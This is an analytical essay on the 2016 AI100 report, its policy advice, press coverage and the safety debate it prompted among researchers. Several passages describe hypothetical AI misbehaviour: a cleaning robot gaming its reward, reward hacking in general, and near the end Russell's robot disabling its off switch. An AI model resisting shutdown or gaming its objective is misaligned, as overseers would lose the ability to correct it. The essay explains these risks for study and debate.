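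The report's appendix states that intelligence "at any reasonable scale invariably requires many different ideas to be integrated". If so, researchers can't reach general AI just by making one method bigger. They have to find out how to combine many methods, which could take a long time. The chapter on healthcare gives the example of a small mobile robot that keeps old people company, which would have to combine language, reasoning, learning, perception and robotics to be useful.

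The panel doesn't say what the "inevitable" limitations are or cite a source for them. Many researchers had the same hunch in 2016, and it was reasonable, but "inevitable" is a strong word for it. The panel wrote the appendix largely from a data-driven point of view, and there it says more carefully that the data-driven approach "has not yet shown itself to be the solution to all problems".

If the panel was right about deep learning's limitations, deep learning alone could not produce general AI and would have to be combined with other methods. The panel's example of such a combination is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten a human Go champion a few months before the report. AlphaGo began with a database of expert human games, improved by playing against itself many times, and used a sophisticated search procedure to choose its moves. The need to combine methods is a reason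 to expect delay, though AlphaGo suggests that the right combination, once found, can be very powerful.

### Calculators, brains and superhuman machines

The panel took its definition of intelligence from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who described it as the quality that lets something "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". The panel read this broadly and placed every intelligent thing on a multidimensional spectrum, including thermostats, cruise control, Go programs and animal brains. It wrote that an arithmetic calculator and a human brain differ in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality" but not in kind.

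This spectrum fits badly with the claim about superhuman robots, at least if that claim covers superintelligence, because nothing in it makes the human level a limit. Machines had long been faster than people at many tasks, and the panel's example is scheduling thousands of flights a day at an airport. Their scale was growing with computing power and data. As for autonomy, Google's cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles, and the panel described them as needing no human input. People were far ahead only in generality, and the panel rightly said that human intelligence had no match for "sheer versatility". But it described this as the position "to date", and it also wrote that the spectrum gives the human brain no special status.

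The two views don't strictly contradict each other. Engineers may never close a difference of degree if some obstacle stops them. A ladder and a tower to the Moon, for example, differ only in height, but nobody can build the tower. The panel needed to identify such an obstacle but didn't.

The report could have used the argument from computational complexity that Horvitz and Dietterich published in 2015. But problems too hard for a smarter machine are also too hard for people, so the argument limits how far a machine could surpass us and gives no reason to think it must stop at our level.

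The panel could also have argued from the many dimensions of intelligence. "Superhuman" suggests a single ranking with machines above people. On a spectrum with many dimensions, machines could be far ahead of people on some and behind on others, as they were in 2016. That is a good reason to distrust accounts in which machines overtake people on a particular day. But to conclude that superhuman machines are "probably" impossible, the panel would have needed a reason why machines must always stay behind on at least one dimension that matters.

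Lance Fortnow, another sceptic, believes that people think in ways no computer can. His belief is open to dispute, but if true, it would justify doubt about superhuman machines. The 2016 panel could not use this argument because it had denied any difference in kind between human and machine intelligence.

### What the footnotes cite

The full report has 161 footnotes, but the executive summary has none, so its finding about an imminent threat and its statement about long-term goals have no source. The overview has one footnote, which is attached to a warning about badly informed regulation and cites a newspaper article on bias in AI. The overview's statements about superhuman robots and about machines choosing to harm people therefore have no source either.

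In the employment chapter, the panel attributes the fear that AI will replace all jobs only to "some quarters", without a footnote. Nearby notes cite books and articles by panel member Brynjolfsson and his co-authors about policies for sharing the gains from technology and the difficulty of measuring those gains. These works don't estimate how soon machines could do all human work.

None of the 161 footnotes in AI100's report cites Bostrom, Stuart Russell or any research on the safety of advanced AI. The report cites two papers by Horvitz, one on forecasting traffic and the other on predicting where drivers are going, but not his article with Dietterich on the risks of AI. It otherwise cites sources freely, including three works on generating exam questions automatically, about a dozen Wikipedia articles, and a photograph of a Sharp pocket calculator.

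Readers can normally find the evidence for a summary's claims in a later chapter, but the report had no such chapter on this subject. A summary for the public doesn't need a footnote on every sentence, and the panel had decided to give little weight to positions it found too pessimistic. Still, the panel could have written a paragraph acknowledging that some respected researchers disagreed and explaining what they thought and why it was not persuaded.

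The report's purpose, as Grosz and Stone describe it, makes this omission more serious. They quote the philosopher James Moor, who observed that people in ethical arguments mostly agree about values and disagree about facts. The report was meant to supply AI researchers' expertise on the facts. That works well for the reliability of robot arms, which the experts had studied for years. But the experts disagreed about whether machines could ever surpass people, as the Asilomar panel had shown, and readers of the 2016 report would not learn of this disagreement.

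### What the panel did not claim

The panel did not rule out long-term risk. Four of its five statements have a time limit, and all five contain some hedge or restriction. It wrote that no general AI existed at the time, but did not call it impossible. In the policy section, it admitted that nobody could foresee future AI technologies and their effects "with perfect clarity", so it wanted governments to keep re-evaluating their policies.

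In the executive summary, AI100's panel describes work on "the safety and reliability of AI technologies" as important and says that public fear might impede it. The panel also asks for more research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. The headings of its three recommendations don't include the word "safety", but in explaining the third, the panel calls for methods to "assess and affect" the safety of AI systems along with their other impacts.

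A robot that learns by trial and error has to try things it has never done before, and the panel noted in a technical passage that it must do so without errors that "harm the system itself or others". Safety researchers were working on the same problem, which they called safe exploration. The problem becomes harder as machines become more capable, because a single mistake can do more damage.

In most of the report, "safety" has its everyday engineering meaning, which is that a car should not crash and a surgical robot should not injure the patient. Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021), writing for the next AI100 panel in *Annotations on the 2016 Report*, observe that views on social and ethical concerns had shifted between the two reports, and that the use of terms such as "safety" and "security" reflects this. They also found that the 2016 panel had often balanced a possible harm with an abstract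 description of a better future that careful deployment could bring. The 2016 panel does something similar in the passage on threats to humankind, where it says that machines with long-term goals are unlikely to be developed soon, then immediately turns to the "potentially profound positive impacts" of useful applications.

The recommendations were broad enough to include research on controlling machines more capable than people, and a sympathetic funder could have paid for it as safety research. The panel did not specifically ask for that work, although loss of control had one of the longest entries in Horvitz's memo that launched AI100.

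## What the report asked of governments and how it was received in 2016

The last main part of the 2016 report covers public policy in eight pages. The panel expected AI to do far more good than harm, and it based its advice to governments on that expectation. It also treated public fear of AI as a danger in itself.

### Fear as a danger

In the executive summary, AI100's panel warned that if people approach AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", they will make missteps that slow its development or "drive it underground", which would hinder work on making AI safe and reliable.

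The panel didn't explain how this would happen or give an example. A ban could plausibly lead researchers to work in secret, or to move to a country without a ban, where outsiders can't inspect what they build. But in 2016 fear of AI was also leading people to fund safety research. Musk, for example, had helped fund the grant programme that supported panel member David Parkes.

In its closing pages, which are online as AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, the panel said it thought pressure for tougher regulation was inevitable. It warned that misunderstanding of AI, "especially against a background of scare-mongering", could turn people against technologies that might benefit everyone. It called this a "tragic mistake" but did not say who was scare-mongering.

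When the report came out, Grosz told Stanford News that being open about how AI systems are designed and deployed would build trust and "avert unjustified fear and suspicion". Openness is more useful than reassurance because it also helps people discover which fears are justified.

### The three recommendations

The panel first recommended that governments at every level build up technical expertise in AI. Officials without it may refuse to permit something useful, or take a company's word and approve a sensitive system that nobody has properly checked. This reasoning is more even-handed than the passage on scare-mongering, where only excessive caution counts as a tragic mistake.

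The panel also wanted governments to remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI systems. The report's policy chapter names two American laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Some readings of these laws left it unclear whether a professor or journalist could take apart a company's AI system to see how it worked. This is the panel's most specific recommendation and probably the most valuable for safety, since otherwise the public has to rely on what companies choose to reveal.

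Finally, the panel asked for more public and private funding for interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects on society. Researchers might work out, for example, who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes, or what protection to offer people whose skills AI makes obsolete.

None of these recommendations depends on a view about superintelligence. A government would need experts and outside inspection at least as much to regulate general AI in the future as to regulate cars.

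### Why the panel opposed regulating "AI" in general

American agencies already regulated AI according to its use. The Food and Drug Administration covered medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration drones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission automated trading. The panel wanted to keep this arrangement. Its consensus, in a chapter AI100 reprinted as *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* (2021), was that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be "misguided", because AI has no clear definition and the risks differ greatly between domains.

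The report's point about differing risks is good. A program that reads X-rays and a program that advises judges on bail can both do harm, but a regulator needs to understand medicine to check the first and criminal justice to check the second. The point about definitions is weaker, because legislators can specify which systems a law covers even if scientists disagree about what "AI" means.

The panel knew that regulation by sector had gaps, because developers often build software from ready-made components and the same component might end up in a video game or a medical device. The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every component's author to medical standards, but it also didn't want unregulated components in safety-critical systems. It did not solve this problem, but asked for regulators with more expertise.

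A footnote in the report cites *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 paper by panel member Ryan Calo. The panel conceded that it could be "tempting" to create new institutions that gather expertise and set standards across many fields. A central body that only advised other agencies was consistent with the panel's consensus, but the panel did not recommend one.

Regulation by sector suits specialised systems, but a general AI would work in many sectors at once. None of the agencies the panel listed was responsible for making sure that people could still switch such a system off.

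### The evidence from privacy law

The panel looked to privacy regulation for evidence on what makes regulation work. It drew on *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), in which Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared corporate behaviour in the United States and four European countries. According to AI100's summary, strict and detailed rules in countries such as Spain and France led to a "compliance mentality". Companies there focused on avoiding fines, which discouraged both innovation and strong privacy protection.

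The United States and Germany set vaguer goals but combined them with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement. Companies there hired privacy professionals, dealt with outside critics and adapted their practices as technology changed. The transparency requirements also allowed campaigners and journalists to put pressure on companies. The panel doesn't report how the fifth country did.

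The panel concluded that AI regulators should encourage the same habits. This seems reasonable for a problem like biased lending software, because the harm recurs, outsiders can detect it if they are allowed to look, and the company can correct its system afterwards. Detailed rules would also go out of date quickly because AI changes so fast.

The lesson is much less convincing for irreversible harm, because fines work when a company still has time to learn from them. The panel noted that the Food and Drug Administration tells developers of some medical software in advance which engineering practices to follow. It didn't ask whether those rules had also bred a compliance mentality, although they would have been a closer comparison for dangerous AI than privacy law.

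Five countries are also a small sample, and Spain and Germany differ in many ways besides privacy law. The panel mostly reports how companies organised themselves and gives no figures for how often they misused personal data. A later article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, is far bleaker about privacy. It describes the main function of AI-driven data analysis as capturing personal information and building profiles to sell people "goods and agendas", and calls for national regulation.

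Mulligan, the book's co-author, sat on AI100's Standing Committee. The preface lists her as a member and a footnote credits her for the book, but the panel doesn't point out the connection. Her membership is no reason to doubt the research, and a committee on AI and society could well use an expert on privacy. Still, the panel's main evidence on regulation came from somebody close to the project, and it cited no study that reached a different result.

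Even if the book is right, it supports more regulation than the panel recommended. The successful countries had broad legal mandates, compulsory transparency and enforcement. The panel praised all of these, but its three recommendations don't include governments adopting them for AI.

### The headlines

The New York Times, the BBC, NPR and others covered the report shortly after its release, according to Grosz and Stone. Stanford's announcement opened with the need for a debate on how to share the gains from AI, and left out the report's finding about threats to humankind.

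Other outlets led with robots. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* opens by telling readers they can forget about robot attacks, "at least anytime soon". The headline is closer to the report than it looks, since the panel had written that machines with their own long-term goals and intent were unlikely in the near future. But people who read only the headline would not learn that AI might cause harm unintentionally. The article also slightly misquotes the panel's main finding, using wording it took from Fast Company.

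In the same article, Stone describes a fear that robots will "all of a sudden" be able to do many things people don't want, and will do them "spontaneously". Safety researchers mostly feared something else, as their letters to the White House show.

By late November, at least one headline had turned the panel's judgement about the near future into a confirmed fact about AI, with no time limit. *AI Robot Isn't Dangerous To Humankind, Stanford Study Confirms* (2016), published by the minor website Jobs & Hire, keeps the word "imminent" only in the text. The story cites Digital Trends and was at least third-hand.

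More careful readers kept the report's qualification about the near future. In November, the technologist Adrian Colyer's blog quoted the report's sentences on the subject, including that qualification, though he skipped the policy recommendations.

Horvitz was careful too when he presented the report in December 2016. Under his heading about the "Rise of the Machines", he quoted word for word the finding that there was no cause for concern about an imminent threat from AI and the statement that no machine had long-term goals of its own. He left out the much bolder claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible.

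Earlier in the same slides, Horvitz listed findings of the 2009 Asilomar panel, including the need to study how to specify and control the behaviour of AI systems, and the relevance of "containment", which means keeping a system from acting on the outside world. Unlike the report's readers, his audience could therefore see that AI researchers had taken the problem of control seriously. The heading still linked the concern to a film about killer robots, and Horvitz did not name anyone who held it.

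### The White House report of October 2016

On 12 October 2016, six weeks after AI100's report came out, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council coordinates science policy across the US government. Unlike AI100's panel, it discussed superintelligence directly, describing the intelligence explosion and a possible outcome in which people lose control of their destiny or even die out.

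The council then concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that for now the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears are justified. It wanted the government to tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

This is a better argument for setting superintelligence aside than any in AI100's report, because it works even if superintelligence is possible. But it depends on the two sets of policies being the same, and the council didn't compare them. Somebody who expected superintelligence in 2040 would probably want far more research on control than somebody who never expected it, and might also want to prevent a race between companies or countries.

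The council's views on timing are also hard to reconcile. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the council cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Both could be right only if nearly all of that chance fell between 2036 and 2040. The council also cites a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That gave it some reason to discount the survey, but just as much reason to doubt the letter's confident forecast.

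The council proposed handling the uncertainty by watching for milestones, which works only if they appear early enough. Researchers at its workshops suggested several, such as a robot that can do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person, or a single method that replaces several existing ones. A federal subcommittee would report on progress to senior officials. President Obama similarly told Wired that if people watch for signs of general intelligence, later generations will be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

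The council also warned that if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive, progress would be harder to monitor and public concern might grow. AI100's panel had described the reverse, with public fear driving AI underground.

The council also gave several pages to safety and control. It quoted five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that uses a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. The council recommended that AI researchers and safety professionals work together to help AI safety engineering mature as a field.

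### How much AI100 influenced the White House

The White House held its workshops from 24 May to 7 July 2016 and stopped accepting public comments on 22 July. AI100's report came out more than a month after that, so the published report can't have shaped the workshops, although Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that it "helped shape" both the workshops and the reports that followed from them.

Panel members may have contributed in person or shown officials their drafts, which existed from February. Stanford co-hosted one of the workshops, as did the University of Washington, where Calo worked. But Grosz and Stone don't describe any such contribution.

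The National Science and Technology Council's October report could more plausibly have drawn on AI100's, since its writers had six weeks to read the earlier report. They cite it for the history of AI and as an example of an effort to forecast the field, but not for its policy advice. The council agreed with AI100 that agencies need more technical experts and that existing regulations should be adapted to AI, but it attributed the case against broad regulation to a "general consensus" among commenters. Nothing in the council's report shows that it took these conclusions from AI100.

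The evidence of interest from Finland is clearer. Grosz and Stone report that when the prime minister announced a new national AI strategy in February 2017, he invited Stone to speak.

The council's account of the public comments is open to dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) found that many of the 161 comments called for precautionary measures. Discrimination and inequality prompted the most restrictive proposals, and job losses were a secondary concern. The three writers, who published the paper with the Mercatus Center, favour letting companies innovate without asking permission, so they had a motive to stress the threat of regulation. Both accounts could be true, because a person can oppose a general AI law and still want oversight of software that judges use.

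In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published evidence that a commercial program of this kind, used by some American judges, produced racially biased risk scores. If Thierer and colleagues are right, the strongest demands for regulation came from people worried about such harm and had little to do with tales of superhuman robots.

### What safety researchers told the White House

Safety researchers also answered the White House's call for comments, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published extracts in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The extracts don't fit the panel's fear that alarm about AI would lead to bad regulation. Nate Soares of MIRI recommended against broad regulatory intervention because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI and AI could save lives in the near term. He wanted policymakers to encourage technical research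 on safety and, in the long term, to give developers reasons to cooperate rather than race one another.

Soares also rejected the Hollywood story in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. He worried that machines might pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what people had intended. His argument doesn't depend on machines being sentient or acting spontaneously, whereas the US Chamber of Commerce told the White House that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient.

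Bostrom's submission for the Future of Humanity Institute listed four research topics that were ready for funding:

- *Scalable oversight* means keeping a system on course when people can check its work only occasionally.
- *Interruptibility* means removing any incentive for a system to resist people who try to stop it.
- *Reward hacking* is the problem of systems that take their objective too literally, for example by causing problems in order to earn a reward for solving them.
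- *Value learning* means working out what people want without asking them directly, even though they don't always act rationally.

Several others also wanted public money. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute explained that profits from AI pay for more AI research, but this cycle can leave work on safety and ethics short of funds. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, thought public funding could help researchers start early on systems that learn what their users value, before serious problems arose. Andrew Critch of MIRI was more concerned about how researchers think. He wrote that machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens, whereas security experts search for ways their own systems could fail. He wanted AI researchers to learn the security experts' approach before anyone built a superintelligent machine.

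The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price recalled how I. J. Good had tried to estimate the value of such a machine. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100 billion pounds to the economy. He suggested the machine might be worth a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value might be negative.

The established scientific societies were more sceptical. In its submission, AAAI described most AI researchers as doubtful about superintelligence and warned against curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". But it wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also asked officials to consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them, and on this point it was more open to regulation than MIRI.

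The White House published the comments on 6 September, too late for AI100's panel to use them. The comments suggest that the panel and the safety researchers disagreed more about the danger of AI than about policy. Both opposed broad regulation and wanted more research, but the panel emphasised AI's effects on society, while the safety researchers asked for technical work on controlling AI.

MIRI called the White House report "very promising", even though the council gave superintelligence little weight in current policy. It welcomed the council's acknowledgement of the debate about AI risk and its call for research on longer-term capabilities, neither of which appears in AI100's report.

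## How safety researchers answered, 2016–2019

Safety researchers first answered AI100's report in MIT Technology Review on 1 September 2016, within a day of its release. Georgia Tech's *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016) records the date and the magazine's headline, and gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe* reproduces the text.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, agreed with the panel about AI's opportunities but thought it might have been too hasty in dismissing the risks from unforeseen shifts in technology. He called the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible "controversial" and said some AI researchers considered it too pessimistic about what AI can achieve.

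Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's leading textbook and had just announced a new research centre on keeping AI compatible with human interests. He told the magazine by e-mail that he agreed with the panel that AI was no imminent threat, but disagreed with what he took to be the implied conclusion, "that there is no long-term risk".

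Russell inferred that the panel denied any long-term risk, based on how it dismissed people who had raised long-term concerns. The panel never wrote that there was no such risk. His inference is fair if he had the sentence about superhuman robots in mind, since machines that can't exist can never pose a risk. It is less fair as a reading of the executive summary, where the panel rejected only the "more fantastic predictions" in the popular press.

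Other researchers were pleased with the report. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, who studies autonomous weapons, found it a refreshing change from "the so-called experts of doom". Panel member Oren Etzioni called the report a coming-of-age moment for AI and told the magazine that "the fearmongering is not based on any data".

Few other safety researchers seem to have answered the report directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, discussed the White House report at length that October but apparently published nothing similar about AI100's. MIRI had more to respond to in the White House report, which, as it pointed out, cited a MIRI paper on why famous AI predictions failed. AI100's panel cited no safety research and had no funding to give. The argument over its report was therefore mostly between Etzioni and Russell.

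### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni had already collected his own data. On 20 September 2016 he published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, lists the article under a milder title and summarises the survey in *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The questionnaire quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Its only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

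| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that about 92% of the fellows thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes some of the comments he printed. One fellow expected it to take centuries, "but not never". Another argued that people can write single-purpose programs that compete with humans, but the world does not divide neatly into single problems. A third called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and was tempted to compare him to Donald Trump.

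The survey supports the panel's finding that there was no imminent threat, because none of these very experienced researchers expected superintelligence by 2026. It is much less informative about the period after 2041. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in 300. Anyone who saw a one-in-five chance of it within 25 years but considered a later date more likely also had to choose that answer. Another 113 fellows didn't respond.

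The survey also counts against the panel's boldest claim, that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". Three-quarters of the fellows who answered expected people to build a superintelligence someday. Etzioni may well have known this in time to object, since the questionnaire went out four months before the panel's last meeting. If the panel meant superintelligence, it was siding with a minority of its senior colleagues. If it meant only the walking machines in films, the survey doesn't contradict the claim, but the claim doesn't address Bostrom's worry either.

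### What Dafoe and Russell objected to

Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, answered in the same magazine. Their simplest objection in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is that Etzioni's headline was about a threat to humanity, but he never asked about one in his survey. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers in an earlier survey, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

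Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about timing. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take over 25 years to reach an even chance of human-level AI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Given those results, one would have expected most of Etzioni's fellows to choose "more than 25 years". Russell was one of the fellows and had chosen that answer. Bostrom had written that the typical dates in his own survey gave too little weight to the possibility of late arrival.

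Etzioni had treated the answer "more than 25 years" as evidence that a fellow saw no threat. By that reasoning, Russell and Bostrom, two of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, did not believe it was dangerous. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same reasoning would justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change, most of which are also decades away.

They suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That headline would overstate the result in the other direction, because people can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable, but it is at least about the question the fellows answered.

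Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions often leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. Russell did consider the benefits of AI, and in his slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) he valued human-level AI at roughly $13,500 trillion.

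Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016 and printed below the article, was conciliatory. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Donald Trump and said Bostrom had accepted his apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by the data. He left the other disagreements open, writing that "time will tell", and did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat".

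Etzioni weakened that step when he conceded to Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, though neither urgent nor imminent. Like the panel, he expected a long wait because researchers would first have to turn narrow, highly engineered systems into one that works across a broad range of tasks. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he also argued that AI had a long way to go before people should worry about turning the world over to it. He and Russell therefore agreed that the problem was legitimate and probably distant, but disagreed about whether anyone should work on it yet.

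AI Impacts' larger *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* did ask researchers about danger. Two-thirds of the machine-learning researchers who answered thought the problem Russell describes was at least moderately important, and a third thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Nearly half wanted more safety research, while 11% thought the field already gave safety too much priority.

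This is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's headline, but it doesn't show that the profession was alarmed either. Much depends on what researchers are asked. In a later survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% said their greatest worry was out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. A researcher who sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe can still worry more about criminals using AI next year.

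### The AI100 report in "Human Compatible"

Russell discussed the report again in *Human Compatible* (2019). He quotes it twice in a chapter on bad arguments against worrying about AI, once to illustrate the view that superintelligence is impossible and once the view that it is too soon to worry. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a shorter version of the chapter that October as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*.

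Russell was surprised that AI researchers had written the report's sentence on superhuman robots. Philosophers and mathematicians had long argued that intelligent machines were impossible, and AI researchers had spent decades answering them. The proposal for the 1956 workshop that founded the field started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Russell had ended the first edition of his textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" To his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never publicly denied that success was possible before the report. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

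Russell complains, correctly, that the panel gave "no arguments or evidence whatever" for the claim. He also doubts that such evidence could exist, since it would have to show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. Elsewhere in the chapter he adds that physics allows computers billions of times more powerful than a brain. This is a good argument against the view that superintelligence is impossible in principle. But the panel may have meant only that people will never work out how to build it, which his argument doesn't rule out.

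The comparison with cancer biologists is unfair in other ways. Russell quotes the panel's "probably" but drops it when he discusses the claim. The panel wrote only about superhuman robots, but he also says it denied that human-level AI is possible. The panel's general account of intelligence is close to Russell's, since it described a calculator and a human brain as differing only in degree.

Russell then suspects that the panel's members wanted to avoid the uncomfortable thought that people might lose power to smarter machines, as gorillas lost it to us. He also suspects a tribal instinct to defend AI against outsiders who seem to be attacking it. He offers no evidence for either motive. A few pages later, he objects when Etzioni attributes Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's worries to a fear of new technology, like that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell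 and Etzioni both explained away their opponents' views, but Russell also answered them.

In the same chapter, Russell replies to an argument the panel could have made, that "smarter than people" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. The panel had described intelligence this way, and the writer Kevin Kelly had made the argument itself. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by this argument people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive because people allow it. A machine could likewise be worse than people at several things and still have power over them.

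He agreed with the "no cause for concern" finding in 2016, but in the 2019 book he calls it a straw man, because people who worry about superintelligence had not based their case on its arriving soon. The panel could reply that it was answering the popular press, which was less careful than Bostrom.

### Why a distant danger can matter now

Russell's other objection to the finding is that preparation may have to start long before the danger arrives. If astronomers discovered a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to act, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to deflect it. NASA already works on deflection, although it knows of no asteroid that poses a significant risk in the next hundred years. It has yet to find about 74% of the near-Earth objects larger than 460 feet.

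The argument is that preparing for a danger takes a certain number of years, so people have to start at least that many years before it arrives. If they can't rule out an early arrival or a long preparation, they may have to start while the danger still looks remote.

Etzioni's survey can show how much this matters. If the fellows' answers are treated as probabilities, superintelligence has a 7.5% chance of arriving between 2026 and 2041, a 67.5% chance of arriving later and a 25% chance of never arriving. The survey has no dates for the later arrivals, so the calculation here assumes that the 67.5% is spread evenly over the 75 years from 2041 to 2116, at 0.9 percentage points a year. It also assumes that the 7.5% is spread evenly over its fifteen years, at 0.5 points a year. The table shows the chance that superintelligence arrives before researchers have learned how to control it.

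| Work starts in | If the work takes 5 years | If the work takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0% | 7.5% |
| 2026 | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| 2041 | 12% | 30% |

If the work takes 25 years and starts in 2026, it ends in 2051. The chance that superintelligence has arrived by then is 7.5% plus 0.9 points for each of ten years, or 16.5%. Waiting from 2016 to 2026 has therefore added nine points. If the work takes only five years, the same delay adds 2.5 points.

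These numbers come from a survey that Etzioni read as a reason not to worry. The fellows gave superintelligence no chance of arriving in the first ten years, so the numbers don't depend on anyone expecting it soon. They do depend on the assumption about late arrivals. If the 67.5% is spread over 300 years instead of 75, the ten-year delay adds only 2.25 points to the 25-year project.

If one unprepared arrival in twenty ends in catastrophe, a figure borrowed from the median researcher's estimate of an extremely bad outcome, then the ten-year delay adds nine points times one-twentieth, or 0.45 percentage points, to the chance of catastrophe. With an added risk of about one in 220, a panel writing about city life could reasonably have had other priorities, but somebody should have been working on the problem if the catastrophe might be human extinction.

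A sceptic's best answer is that early work may be wasted. Engineers know what an asteroid is made of and roughly how hard they would have to push it. In 2016 nobody knew what a superintelligence would look like, so researchers could not test their methods on anything similar. Work that would take 25 years if it started in 2016 might take 15 if it started in 2026, when researchers would have better machines to study. In that case, it would finish in 2041 either way.

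Russell's asteroid analogy does not answer this objection. A better answer is that later researchers can only go faster if somebody has already worked out what the problem is, trained people and tried ideas on simpler systems. How much early work shortens later work is an empirical question, and neither Russell nor Etzioni estimated it.

Russell also used the preparation argument against Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's comparison suggests that the danger is remote and that nobody is trying to bring it about, but companies and governments were spending billions on more capable AI. Russell thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

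### Why a machine doesn't need goals of its own

Preparation is worthwhile only if there is something to prepare for. The panel had taken comfort from the fact that no machine had "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent". Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, made a similar point when he wrote that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built it in. Russell argues that a machine can be dangerous without any goals except those people give it:

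1. Engineers usually build a machine to achieve an objective that they specify. The better it achieves the objective, the more intelligent they consider it.
2. The objective leaves out something that people value. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and did not mention his food.
3. A more capable machine finds more ways to achieve the objective, including ways that damage whatever its makers left out.
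4. The machine can't achieve the objective if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them.

In his slides, Russell sums up the last and least obvious step as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot might score one point for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing otherwise. If there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off on the way, its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch first, with only a 1% chance of spoiling the delivery, its expected score rises to 0.99. A robot that picks the option with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of dying and no ill will towards anyone.

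This robot has no "self-sustaining long-term goals" in the panel's sense, because a person gave it its goal and that goal ends when the coffee arrives. The panel's reassurance therefore applies to machines that develop their own goals, as in films, but not to the machines Russell was worried about.

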